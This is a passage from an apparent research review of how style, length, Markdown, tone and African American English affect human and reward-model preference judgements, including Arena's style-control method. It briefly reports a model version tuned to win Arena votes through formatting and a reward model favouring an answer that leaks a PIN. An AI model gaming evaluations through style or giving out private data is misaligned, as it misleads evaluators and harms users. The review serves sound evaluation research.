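None of these studies shows whether people choose a wrong answer in standard English over a correct one in a dialect. Basoah and colleagues withheld the answers so that participants would judge only the agent's manner. Sandoval and colleagues asked about authenticity, and the other two studies had no answer key.

Wu and Aji came closest to testing how dialect affects false labels when they crossed factual errors with a learner's English. But a learner makes mistakes in standard English, while African American English (AAE) follows its own rules. A reader who knows AAE has no reason to treat it as careless, and one who doesn't may not be able to tell it from a learner's mistakes. The effect of dialect on false labels could therefore vary far more between raters than the effect of grammatical errors does.

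No one has yet run the four-version grid with answers by AAE speakers in place of plain prose. Until someone does, a dataset's designer can't assume either that register is harmless or that it outweighs factual accuracy.

### How reward models score dialect

Reward models have been tested more directly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They translated the texts into African American English with two programs, one that applies ten grammar rules and one that respells words to reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

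When the prompt and both answers were in AAE, the reward models picked the better answer less often than in standard English, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models. On the PIN question, one model preferred a refusal when the text was in standard English but preferred an answer that gave out a PIN when it was in AAE. This test measures accuracy rather than preference for a dialect, since both answers were always in the same dialect.

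To measure dialect preference, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed only the dialect of the answer. All 17 models scored the standard version higher on average, even when the prompt was in AAE, so they were not just rewarding answers that matched the user's dialect. The average effect size across the models was 0.62 standard deviations after a standard prompt and 0.57 after an AAE one, so matching the user's dialect made very little difference.

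The translation programs may explain part of this penalty. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated the respelling program's output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. In one translated answer, "upload" became "uploat". A reward model could easily mark that down as a typing error, as one did with Reber and colleagues' film reviews.

Results for human-written texts were much less consistent. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs, most of which matched a tweet in AAE with a human translation into standard English. Nine reward models scored the AAE versions higher, six scored the standard versions higher, and two showed no clear preference. The pairs had no prompts and tweets aren't responses to prompts, so this is an unusual task for a reward model. The results still count against the idea that these models always score AAE lower.

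Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, put the dialect in the question instead. The experiment used reasoning problems that exist in both standard English and AAE, attached the same correct answer to both versions, and had ten reward models score them:

gap = r(standard question, answer) − r(AAE question, answer)

A positive gap means the answer scored higher when the user asked in standard English. Eight of the ten models had an average gap too large to attribute to chance, but the direction of the gap depended on the task. Across all ten, the gap averaged +0.43 for algorithm problems, +0.04 for maths, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. The maths figure was indistinguishable from zero, and no effect exceeded a quarter of a standard deviation. The direction also changed with training. Among reward models from one developer, AI2, the gap was +0.41 for a base version of Llama 8B and −0.19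 after instruction tuning.

Yang then had the reward models score single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Fragments that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than fragments that appeared only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is weak evidence of a preference for dialect, because the two lists don't match in meaning and "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety of English.

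### What survives of a simple penalty

The two papers seem to disagree, but they changed different parts of the exchange.

| Source | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues | Dialect of the answer, translated by rule | The prompt | All 17 models favour standard English |
| Mire and colleagues | Dialect of a short text, written by people | The meaning, with no prompt | Nine models favour AAE, six favour standard English |
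| Yang | Dialect of the question | The answer | Direction depends on the task |
| Yang | Single words and fragments | The question | Dialect-only fragments score higher |

Only the first row compares two answers to the same prompt, the comparison that a reward model learns from preference labels. If asking an algorithm question in AAE lowered the score of every answer by 0.43, the best answer would still lead by the same margin, and training that compares several answers to one question would push the model in the same direction. The gaps that Yang found would distort this training only if some answers lost more than others, and the experiment can't show whether they did because it scored just one answer to each question.

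*The Dialect Tax* therefore narrows the main result of *Rejected Dialects* but doesn't overturn it. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested gave lower scores to answers that a program had rewritten into AAE, but it would be wrong to say that reward models penalise AAE in general. These experiments don't show whether answers written by AAE speakers would receive the same penalty, and the mixed results for tweets are a reason to doubt that it would be as large or as consistent.

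Reward models' penalty on African American English (AAE) need not come from raters. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the datasets behind these models, so raters can rarely have had the chance to reject it. A reward model is built from a language model trained on far more standard English than AAE, and it may score unfamiliar text lower even if raters never did. Recruiting fairer raters would not fix that unless the project also gave them answers in AAE to compare.

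### What models assume about the writer

Other researchers have studied what a model infers about a person from their dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the matched-guise test. They inserted a text in AAE or standard English into a prompt such as "A person who says … is …" and measured how likely the model was to continue with various words. The prompts never mentioned race. The models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE.

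The measure compares two probabilities. For a given trait, it is the average over all pairs of texts of:

ln( P(trait | AAE text) / P(trait | standard text) )

Suppose a model gives "brilliant" a probability of 0.2% after "Ona phn with my grandma" and 0.4% after the same message in standard English. That pair contributes ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69, and the negative sign means the model associates the trait more with standard English.

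Hofmann and colleagues reported that human feedback widened the gap between the stereotypes models openly express about Black people and those they attach to AAE. But they compared finished models, which can differ in many ways besides feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested this more directly by doing the preference training themselves. They applied three training methods to Llama 3 8B, mainly with a public set of preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and repeated one method on Mistral 7B.

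None of this changed the overall pattern of associations with AAE much, though associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more easily. The two papers are compatible, because the gap between open and hidden stereotypes will widen if training improves only the open ones.

Llama 3 associated AAE with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. It also linked AAE with less prestigious jobs, but this was clearest when the AAE and standard texts had different meanings, so the link may partly reflect the topics people wrote about.

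The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to translate about 75,000 training examples into AAE, in case the models had seen too little of it, but the pattern persisted. However, these models were small, and the training adjusted only a small set of added weights. Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3, which had much more training, showed a flatter pattern but associated most traits with standard English.

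These tests measure what a model infers about the writer of a message, so they aren't evidence that raters or reward models prefer answers in standard language. They do suggest that we should expect less from better preference data, because the associations existed before preference training, and labels about which answer is more helpful give a model little reason to change what it infers about the person asking.

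## How to find style effects in votes already collected

A matched-pair test needs new raters and specially written answers. Someone who already has thousands of preference labels can get a cheaper, rougher estimate by checking whether longer, tidier or more cheerful answers win more often than we would expect given which models wrote them. Because this audit needs no answer key, it works on almost any dataset, but it can't show whether a vote for a polished answer was a mistake.

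### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry regression

The best-known audit is style control, which the public voting site Arena (then called Chatbot Arena and run by the research group LMSYS) introduced in August 2024. An ordinary leaderboard gives each model a strength, β, and adjusts the strengths until the Bradley–Terry formula best fits the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds the style of the two answers to the formula.

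The audit starts by counting. For every answer, LMSYS recorded the number of tokens, headings, list items and bold phrases. The last three come from Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for layout. Each count then becomes a difference between the two answers:

z = (count_A − count_B) / (count_A + count_B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. A 20-token gap gives a z of 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, and 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. The formula is less sensible for small counts, because one bold phrase against none gives a z of 1, the same as twenty against none. If neither answer has bold type, the formula divides zero by zero, and the auditor has to set the difference to zero by hand.

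LMSYS then put the features on a common scale and added them to the regression:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each γ is a style coefficient. A positive γ means answers with more of the feature win more often than the two models' strengths predict. Because every model has its own strength β, a good model that always writes at length doesn't raise the length coefficient just by winning. The estimate comes mostly from votes where a model wrote more or less than it usually does against that opponent.

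| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that leads by one unit in length beats an equally strong model's answer sigmoid(0.249) = 56% of the time, and one that leads by one unit in lists wins 51% of the time.

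The second row shows why an auditor who measures only formatting will probably overstate its effect. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was more than three times as large, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient picked up part of the effect of length. The coefficient for length hardly changed when LMSYS added Markdown.

### What style control did to the ranking

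Even small coefficients can matter, because a model that always writes in the same style gets the benefit in every comparison. A coefficient of 0.249 equals about 43 Elo points, and many of the leading models were close enough to share a rank. The table shows where some of them stood overall in August 2024.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
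| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four models that had tied for sixth place ended up between fourth and eighteenth. On hard prompts alone, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh.

LMSYS warned against reading the adjusted ranking as the true one with style bias removed, because the analysis is observational and nobody assigned the lengths at random. In their example, a question needs reasoning, and an answer that works through the steps will be longer and also right more often. Raters who cared only about correctness would still produce a positive length coefficient on such questions, and the adjustment would then remove some of the credit the longer answers got for being correct. The strength terms don't prevent this, since the same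 model may write more on the questions it answers best.

The audit can also miss style effects. None of the four counts measures register, so if raters like formal English, the effect is counted as part of the strength of the models that write it. To control for register, a project would have to score the formality of each answer and add that score as another z. LMSYS said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown, which would avoid the problem much as matched pairs do.

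### Tone, and how Arena treats style now

In April 2025 the site extended the method to emotional tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) used a Gemini model to sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and also counted emojis. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficients were about 0.029 for both headings and a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral tone and −0.043 for a negative one. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004). Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

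The raw win rates suggest a much larger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure also reflects other differences between cheerful and neutral answers, such as their length and which models wrote them. When Chen and colleagues dropped the formatting features and kept only tone and emojis, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, so some of the apparent preference for cheerfulness is due to other features of style.

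Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that these answers went to users who had asked the chatbot to roast them. If so, the tone was part of the task, and preferring it isn't a bias. Tone also differs from assertiveness. A neutral sentence can be completely certain, so these coefficients don't measure whether voters reward confident claims.

Arena still uses style control, and its *FAQ* gives this as one reason for using Bradley–Terry, which is easy to extend with extra features. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the staff noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects on answers from search tools than on ordinary chat, and made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while they studied the difference. That implies the corrected ranking was the usual default elsewhere. Scale AI, a competitor, also uses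 a style-control step, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

The same regression can also control for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias. Any audit should at least include a term for position, unless the project showed its answers in random order.

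LMArena has released data and code that auditors can use for free. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanies a release of 140,000 conversations from 2025, with token and Markdown counts included, and reports that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduces the public package behind the rankings and gives an example of style control. To use this method on another dataset, the auditor needs to know which model wrote each answer. Many projects discard that information, and they should keep it.

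### Finding features without naming them first

Arena's method can find only the effects of features that somebody thought to count. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, ICLR 2026) identifies features from the data instead.

The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each of these differences from only a few active features. It had 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active for any one pair. For each feature, a language model was given five pairs where the feature was especially strong and described what set the answers apart, for instance "uses emojis". The researchers had another model apply each description to 300 new pairs, and kept the description only if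 the results correlated with the feature.

They looked at the votes only after that. For each feature, they fitted a regression controlling for the difference in word count, and calculated how much the predicted win rate changes when the feature is stronger in one answer than in the other. These are some of the results about style.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | How common |
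|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Markdown headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Reddit | Definite, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

So there is no general preference for formal or informal language. Reddit users upvoted slang and definite answers. PRISM participants, whom the organisers had encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, preferred a formal, neutral tone and less definite answers. This fits the survey in which Black Americans wanted different varieties of English for emails and text messages. A project that combines several public datasets may therefore be combining opposite preferences.

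The comparison isn't perfect, because the Reddit texts are comments by people, labeled by upvotes rather than by raters who compared two model answers. Several features also combine style with content. For example, an answer can avoid partisan language without being formal. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the feature with the 14-point penalty covers both admitting uncertainty and dodging the question. Raters have good reason to mark down dodging, so the figure doesn't measure the penalty for hedging alone.

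An average can also hide disagreement among raters. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs had a win rate 48 points lower than answers with bullet points. But when Movva and colleagues let the effect differ from rater to rater, they estimated that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. Raters disagreed more about this feature than about any other. If a dataset records who cast each vote, an auditor should check whether a style effect holds for all raters or only for a large group of them.

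Raters' own explanations offer a way to check features that a machine discovered. Raters in Community Alignment explained some of their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. Asking a language model to guess the raters' reasons seems to work less well. Movva and colleagues tried an existing method of that kind, and its ten leading principles for Arena didn't include the preference for Markdown.

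The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because correctness might dominate the votes on those questions and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The 19 points therefore describe mostly open-ended requests, where a clear layout may be a good reason to prefer an answer. The study shows that people vote for formatting, but it can't show whether they vote for a well-formatted answer over a more accurate one.

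### Why one Markdown effect is so much larger than the other

In Arena votes, Movva and colleagues found that Markdown is associated with a 19-point higher win rate, while LMSYS found coefficients of 0.02 or 0.03. Much of this difference disappears when both results are expressed in the same units.

The 19 points are the difference in the first answer's win rate between pairs where it has more formatting and pairs where the second answer does. If the two cases are symmetrical, the more formatted answer wins about 59.5% of the time, not 69%, and the less formatted one wins 40.5%. In the LMSYS analysis, an answer that leads by one unit in each of headings, lists and bold gains 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.074. This gives it a 51.8% chance of winning against its opponent's 48.2%, a gap of nearly 4 points.

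The difference of roughly 19 against 4 still needs explaining. Some of it must come from the questions, since LMSYS kept the maths and coding questions that the later study removed. The two teams also measured length differently, one as a ratio and the other as a difference in word count. Finally, the discovered feature picks up the contrast between a page of headings and a page of prose, and a one-unit lead on three counts may be a milder contrast than that.

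The most important difference is probably that Movva and colleagues had no strength terms for the models. If the models that write the most Markdown also give the best answers, their regression attributes some of the effect of that quality to the Markdown. Strength terms made a large difference in *The State of HUMAINE* (2026), in which Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, analysed about 50,000 votes by people in the UK and US who had talked to two anonymous models. Without strength terms, one standard deviation more sycophancy multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.33. Adding them reduced the multiplier to 1.12, which removed about 60% of the effect. If the Markdown effect shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 19 points to about 8, but nobody has checked this.

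Which number to use depends on the question. Including the strength terms makes sense when testing whether raters are biased, because otherwise the habits of good models can look persuasive. But a reward model is not given the identity of the model that wrote an answer, so it can pick up the whole association between Markdown and winning, whatever the cause. The larger figure is therefore the better guide to what a reward model will learn.

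Prolific's data are also evidence against a universal preference for long answers. With strength terms included, one standard deviation more verbosity multiplied the odds of winning by 0.96, compared with 1.28 for length in the LMSYS regression. The raters, conversations and measures all differ, so it's hard to say why the results do. Better-calibrated answers did slightly worse in Prolific's votes, with an odds ratio of 0.91, which fits the other evidence that people penalise hedging. However, Prolific used AI judges to score these features, and it has a commercial interest in showing that recruited raters have good judgement.

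In one of its failed experiments, the team had a language model explain why people had chosen certain answers, turned the explanations into features, and then scored the conversations again without showing the scorer which answer had won. The new features made predictions slightly worse. An explanation written by someone who knows the result can sound convincing but have no predictive value, so whoever scores the style of an answer should not see the vote.

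### Citations

Citations are hard to treat only as polish because readers can also use them to check an answer. *Plausibility as Failure* couldn't separate the appeal of references from that of dense writing. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) came closer with a regression on two sets of votes about scientific questions. One set has 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and the other has only 169 by people with doctoral-level training. Both groups could open the sources.

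The regression separates the number of citations from their diversity, which it measures by entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0, and an answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. The regression also includes each answer's length and how much it contains that the other answer doesn't.

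| One standard deviation more of | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | – | −10.1 points |
| Length | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |

Researchers preferred answers that drew on more varied sources but had fewer citations overall. When source diversity is held fixed, extra citations are mostly repeats, so the preference for fewer may come from people tiring of seeing the same paper cited in every sentence, not from a dislike of sources. They also penalized mismatched citations, which seems sensible because a reference that leads nowhere can be a sign that the model invented it.

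As Hou and colleagues point out, the effects are correlations. The larger ones also come from very few votes. More importantly, none of the measures records whether a cited paper supports the claim, so an answer with ten varied but irrelevant references would score well on diversity. We therefore can't tell from the study whether experts reward citations for supporting the claims or just for being there. The results do suggest that an AI judge is a poor substitute for experts in this kind of audit, since none of the four tested penalized mismatched citations as strongly as the experts did.

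### Surge AI's case against Arena votes

The harshest criticism of public votes comes from Surge AI, which sells expert labelling and so competes with free volunteers. In an undated post, it describes Arena's voters as people who skim for two seconds and choose whatever is long, bold and full of emojis. Its staff looked at 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

In one of the two examples that accompany the figure, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. In the other, they preferred an answer that claimed a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. These votes are false labels of the kind that matters most, but two examples don't show how common such labels are.

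The 52% figure doesn't settle that either. Surge AI doesn't say how it picked the votes, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which answer had won. It also doesn't say how it treated ties, which Arena allows and which make disagreement more likely. Two people who each pick one of two answers by tossing a coin will disagree half the time, so the figure, taken at face value, means that the votes contain no information about quality as Surge AI sees it. That could be true of a sample of close contests or open-ended questions, where experts might disagree with each other about as often, but it would be very surprising for a random sample that included obviously bad answers.

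The Arena regressions support Surge AI's claim about length and, more weakly, its claim about formatting, but not its claim about emojis. Since September 2025, Arena has also filtered out people whose voting patterns look arbitrary, which contradicts Surge AI's claim that nobody removes careless voters. The filter should catch people who click at random, but it won't catch those who sincerely vote for whichever answer looks better.

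Llama 4 Maverick is stronger evidence. Meta entered a special version of the model in 2025, and the site's operators later said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Surge AI describes it answering a question about the time with bullet points, bold type and emojis. The experimental version later dropped when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone, as one would expect if style had earned part of its score. Meta evidently thought these votes were worth pursuing and chose this style to win them.

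Finding out how often Arena's voters reward a false answer would take a random sample of votes on questions that have an answer key, and judges who don't know which answer won. The auditor could then add correctness to the regression:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + κc + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here c is 1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. As in the matched-pair test, polish would outweigh correctness whenever the polished answer's style advantage was worth more than κ. The estimate would still be observational, but it would put correctness and style on the same scale, which none of the audits of Arena's votes described here has done.

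## Choosing raters, questions and presentation

An audit can detect style effects only after people have voted. Those planning a project can try to prevent these effects by choosing different raters, asking different questions or changing how the answers look. Most of the evidence on these choices concerns how well raters agree, which is a poor guide to style bias because people who share a bias agree with each other.

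### Crowdworkers and experts

A good record on a crowdwork site is weak protection against polish bias. Wu and Aji accepted only workers who had completed over 5,000 assignments with a success rate of at least 99%, and made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a vote. The workers' ratings still imply that they would choose a fluent, badly wrong answer over a correct one 41% of the time. The study's 20 raters with master's degrees did better and were less swayed by length, but they spent about two minutes on each comparison and may simply have read more carefully.

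Specialists can be swayed by length too. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause, at three levels of quality, by asking for more or less depth, precision, completeness and similar virtues. When the lawyers compared two answers, they chose the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time.

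But the better answers were usually longer. The researchers therefore regenerated the weaker answer in each pair to make it longer than the better one, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that share holds for all the comparisons, the lawyers would pick the better answer only about 56% of the time when length didn't indicate which one it was. A longer legal answer may well be better because it covers more exceptions, so not all of this is bias. But a project can't assume that hiring experts will prevent length bias.

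### Speakers of the variety

Whether raters speak a dialect may affect how they judge answers that contain it. Most of the evidence comes from people labelling offensive posts. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reviews findings that people unfamiliar with African American English (AAE) are more likely to label AAE posts racist, and that Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork site, has disproportionately few AAE speakers. It also cites work in which experts and crowdworkers had similar biases, so expertise does not make up for unfamiliarity with the dialect.

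*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared AAE tweets with tweets that were merely vulgar. White annotators and liberal annotators rated the AAE tweets as more racist, while Black annotators and conservative annotators did not. The differences were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and came from an exploratory analysis.

These results are a good reason to include AAE speakers when raters have to understand AAE. But AAE speakers may still prefer standard English in a model's answers, as many did in Basoah and colleagues' survey. Existing votes are unlikely to settle the question. *BA-DPO* (2026), which presents a training method that corrects for biases raters share, reports no known public preference dataset that both identifies its raters and has answers with a race-coded or gender-coded marker.

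### Filtering raters by agreement or consistency

Filtering for agreement can make a shared bias worse. HelpSteer3 kept the three scores that agreed most closely. Suppose a polished answer contains an error that three of five raters miss. Those three prefer it by 2 points, and the two who catch the error prefer the other answer by 2. The average of all five scores is 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the team would have excluded the pair as a tie. Keeping the three closest scores instead discards both raters who caught the error and leaves a unanimous but wrong preference for the polished answer.

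A screening test can have the same effect if its answer key comes from a majority vote. Suppose that 70% of applicants always pick the polished answer, 30% always pick the right one, and the polished answer is wrong in a fifth of the test questions. The key will be wrong on that fifth. The 70% will match the key every time, while the 30% will match it only 80% of the time, so a pass mark of 90% rejects everyone who was always right. If the real work resembles the test, this filtering raises agreement between raters from about 92% to 100%, and the share of false labels from 14% to 20%.

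Another approach is to remove raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. They counted a rater as inconsistent on two similar prompts if their scores differed by at least 15 points. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

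The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, so filtering out the other half changed which opinions the data represented as well as reducing noise. Part of the gap may arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The paper's summary gives 13 points as the shift caused by filtering, but removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average only about half as far.

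The experiment had no answer key, so it can't show that the new verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. They also didn't test style bias, which raters can show with perfect consistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that a questionnaire would not identify inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. Inconsistency was common in PRISM too. Scores differed by at least 15 points for a fifth of the nearly identical items that the same person had scored more than once. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

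To screen for style bias, a project needs test questions with an answer key, including some where the plainer answer is correct. A separate score on those questions would reveal applicants who choose polish over correctness, even if most applicants do. None of these studies tried this. Applicants may take more care over a test than over the job, so it would be wise to mix similar questions into the ordinary work.

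### One overall choice or separate scores

A rating form can ask for one overall choice or for separate judgements of correctness and style. Separate judgements make a dataset easier to interpret, because researchers interested only in correctness can ignore the style ratings. Wu and Aji asked judges to compare answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. Doing so significantly improved GPT-4's judgements, especially of accuracy, but not the crowdworkers'.

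The halo effect is a likely reason. A rater normally reads the whole answer before filling in any box, and the resulting general impression can affect every score, as it did when raters found factual errors in answers that merely belonged to another prompt. A simple model is:

correctness score = rater's judgement of the facts + h × general impression

Here h is the strength of the halo effect. If polish adds one point to the general impression and h is 0.4, polish adds 0.4 points to the correctness score. Discarding the style score doesn't remove those 0.4 points, and summing several scores counts the effect several times.

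Hosking and colleagues gave each question to a different group of raters, which stops people from adjusting one score to match another. But a rater who judges only correctness still sees the answer's headings. Asking about correctness first gets that score before the rater commits to an overall verdict, but the rater has already read the answer and formed an impression of it. These studies didn't test question order, so only this reasoning supports putting correctness first.

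*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked people about content and style separately and found that they agreed more about content. This suggests that people can treat the two as different questions, but style may still have influenced their answers about content, since a shared halo effect would also produce agreement.

Detailed written criteria don't clearly help either. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also scored answers against rubrics that legal experts had written for each task. The better answer got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Filling in each rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 for a side-by-side choice. On individual criteria, about three-quarters of comparisons were ties. The rubrics may not have covered the qualities the researchers varied.

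This argument for an overall choice may be weaker than it first appears. The rubrics may have done worse partly because they gave less credit for length. Without help from length, the estimate for side-by-side choices is 56%, hardly better than the rubrics' 54.2%. Yang and colleagues can't confirm this explanation, because their follow-up on length covered only side-by-side choices.

### Single ratings and side-by-side choices

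Raters can score one answer at a time or choose between two shown together. *JudgmentBench* and *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared these formats in people, and the second paper also tested GPT-3.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested only language models.

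| Source | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | People and GPT-3.5 | The two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs |
| Yang and colleagues | Lawyers, with similar results from AI judges | Side-by-side choices matched the intended quality order more often |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Four open models | Restyling the losing answer flipped 35% of side-by-side choices and 9% of results from single scores |
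| Kondapally and colleagues | Three models | Models judged AAE tweets more negatively than standard ones, and the gap grew side by side |

The 60% figure makes the formats look more different than they are. Bansal and colleagues had people score answers from 1 to 7, and separately had them pick the better of two answers or call them equal. On 45% of the 500 pairs that people judged, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners on only 14%.

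The two formats agreed 63% of the time, counting cases where one gave a tie and the other a winner as half an agreement. By the same measure, one person's side-by-side choices agreed with the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time. Changing the format may therefore affect the results little more than changing the rater does.

Bansal and colleagues give conflicting evidence on whether rating answers individually or comparing them in pairs rewards style more. Their summary reports that people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accurate ones when comparing two. In their worked example, however, people preferred the denser answer in the comparison and scored it lower when rating answers individually. The answers people preferred in comparisons were not longer on average than the ones they rejected, but the study capped all answers at 128 tokens.

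The clearest evidence that side-by-side comparison amplifies the effect of style comes from model judges. Tripathi and colleagues started with pairs of answers that a model had already judged, and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The judges' side-by-side choices then changed about four times as often as the results from scoring each answer separately.

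One explanation is that a direct comparison draws attention to whatever differs. When two answers followed every formatting instruction equally well, single scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while side-by-side choices tied only 2% to 7%, even though the model judges could declare a tie. The result doesn't seem to come from single scores missing real differences, though a scale that produces so many ties might do that. In another test, one answer broke some of the instructions. Making that answer more assertive sharply reduced how often the judges chose correctly side by side, but had little effect on their single scores.

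Some of the flips may have been reasonable. The rewriting instructions were to change only the tone, but also to make it assertive, with "no room for doubt". Following them would have removed justified doubt from any answer that expressed it, which changes the content.

Kondapally and colleagues had models score tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness, using 2,019 pairs that expressed the same thing in African American English and standard English. Presenting the two versions together increased the gap between the dialects' scores, though less consistently in other versions of Llama. Although the models were scoring tweets rather than voting on answers, the result fits the idea that a comparison makes style more noticeable.

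People may respond differently from models when comparing answers directly. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people called 31% of pairs equal, far more than the models that Tripathi and colleagues tested. Style can also influence people who rate one answer at a time. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people saw answers singly, and longer explanations still raised their trust.

There is no good evidence yet that having human raters score responses one at a time, instead of comparing them, would reduce style bias. When raters do compare responses, allowing ties is an easy precaution, because a rater who sees no difference in content then doesn't have to choose by style.

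### Warnings about style

A project can also tell raters what to ignore. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that people were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when they were made explicitly aware that it was in African American English (AAE). Information about register can therefore change human judgements, but it may not make them more accurate, since some people might also start to excuse tweets that really are offensive.

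Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect had the opposite effect on models, widening the gap between AAE and standard English. Tripathi and colleagues told AI judges to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and not to let length influence them. The judges still favoured wordy, assertive and flattering answers in side-by-side comparisons. A warning that works on people may therefore fail on AI judges, so testing instructions on AI judges is a poor way to choose them for people.

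None of these experiments warned human raters about polish in model answers. Such a warning could easily make raters overcorrect and mark down a clear layout to prove that it hadn't swayed them. Matched pairs can detect this. If raters choose the polished version of a correct answer 65% of the time without the warning and 40% with it, the warning has replaced a bias toward polish with a bias against it.

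### Stripping formatting and rewriting answers

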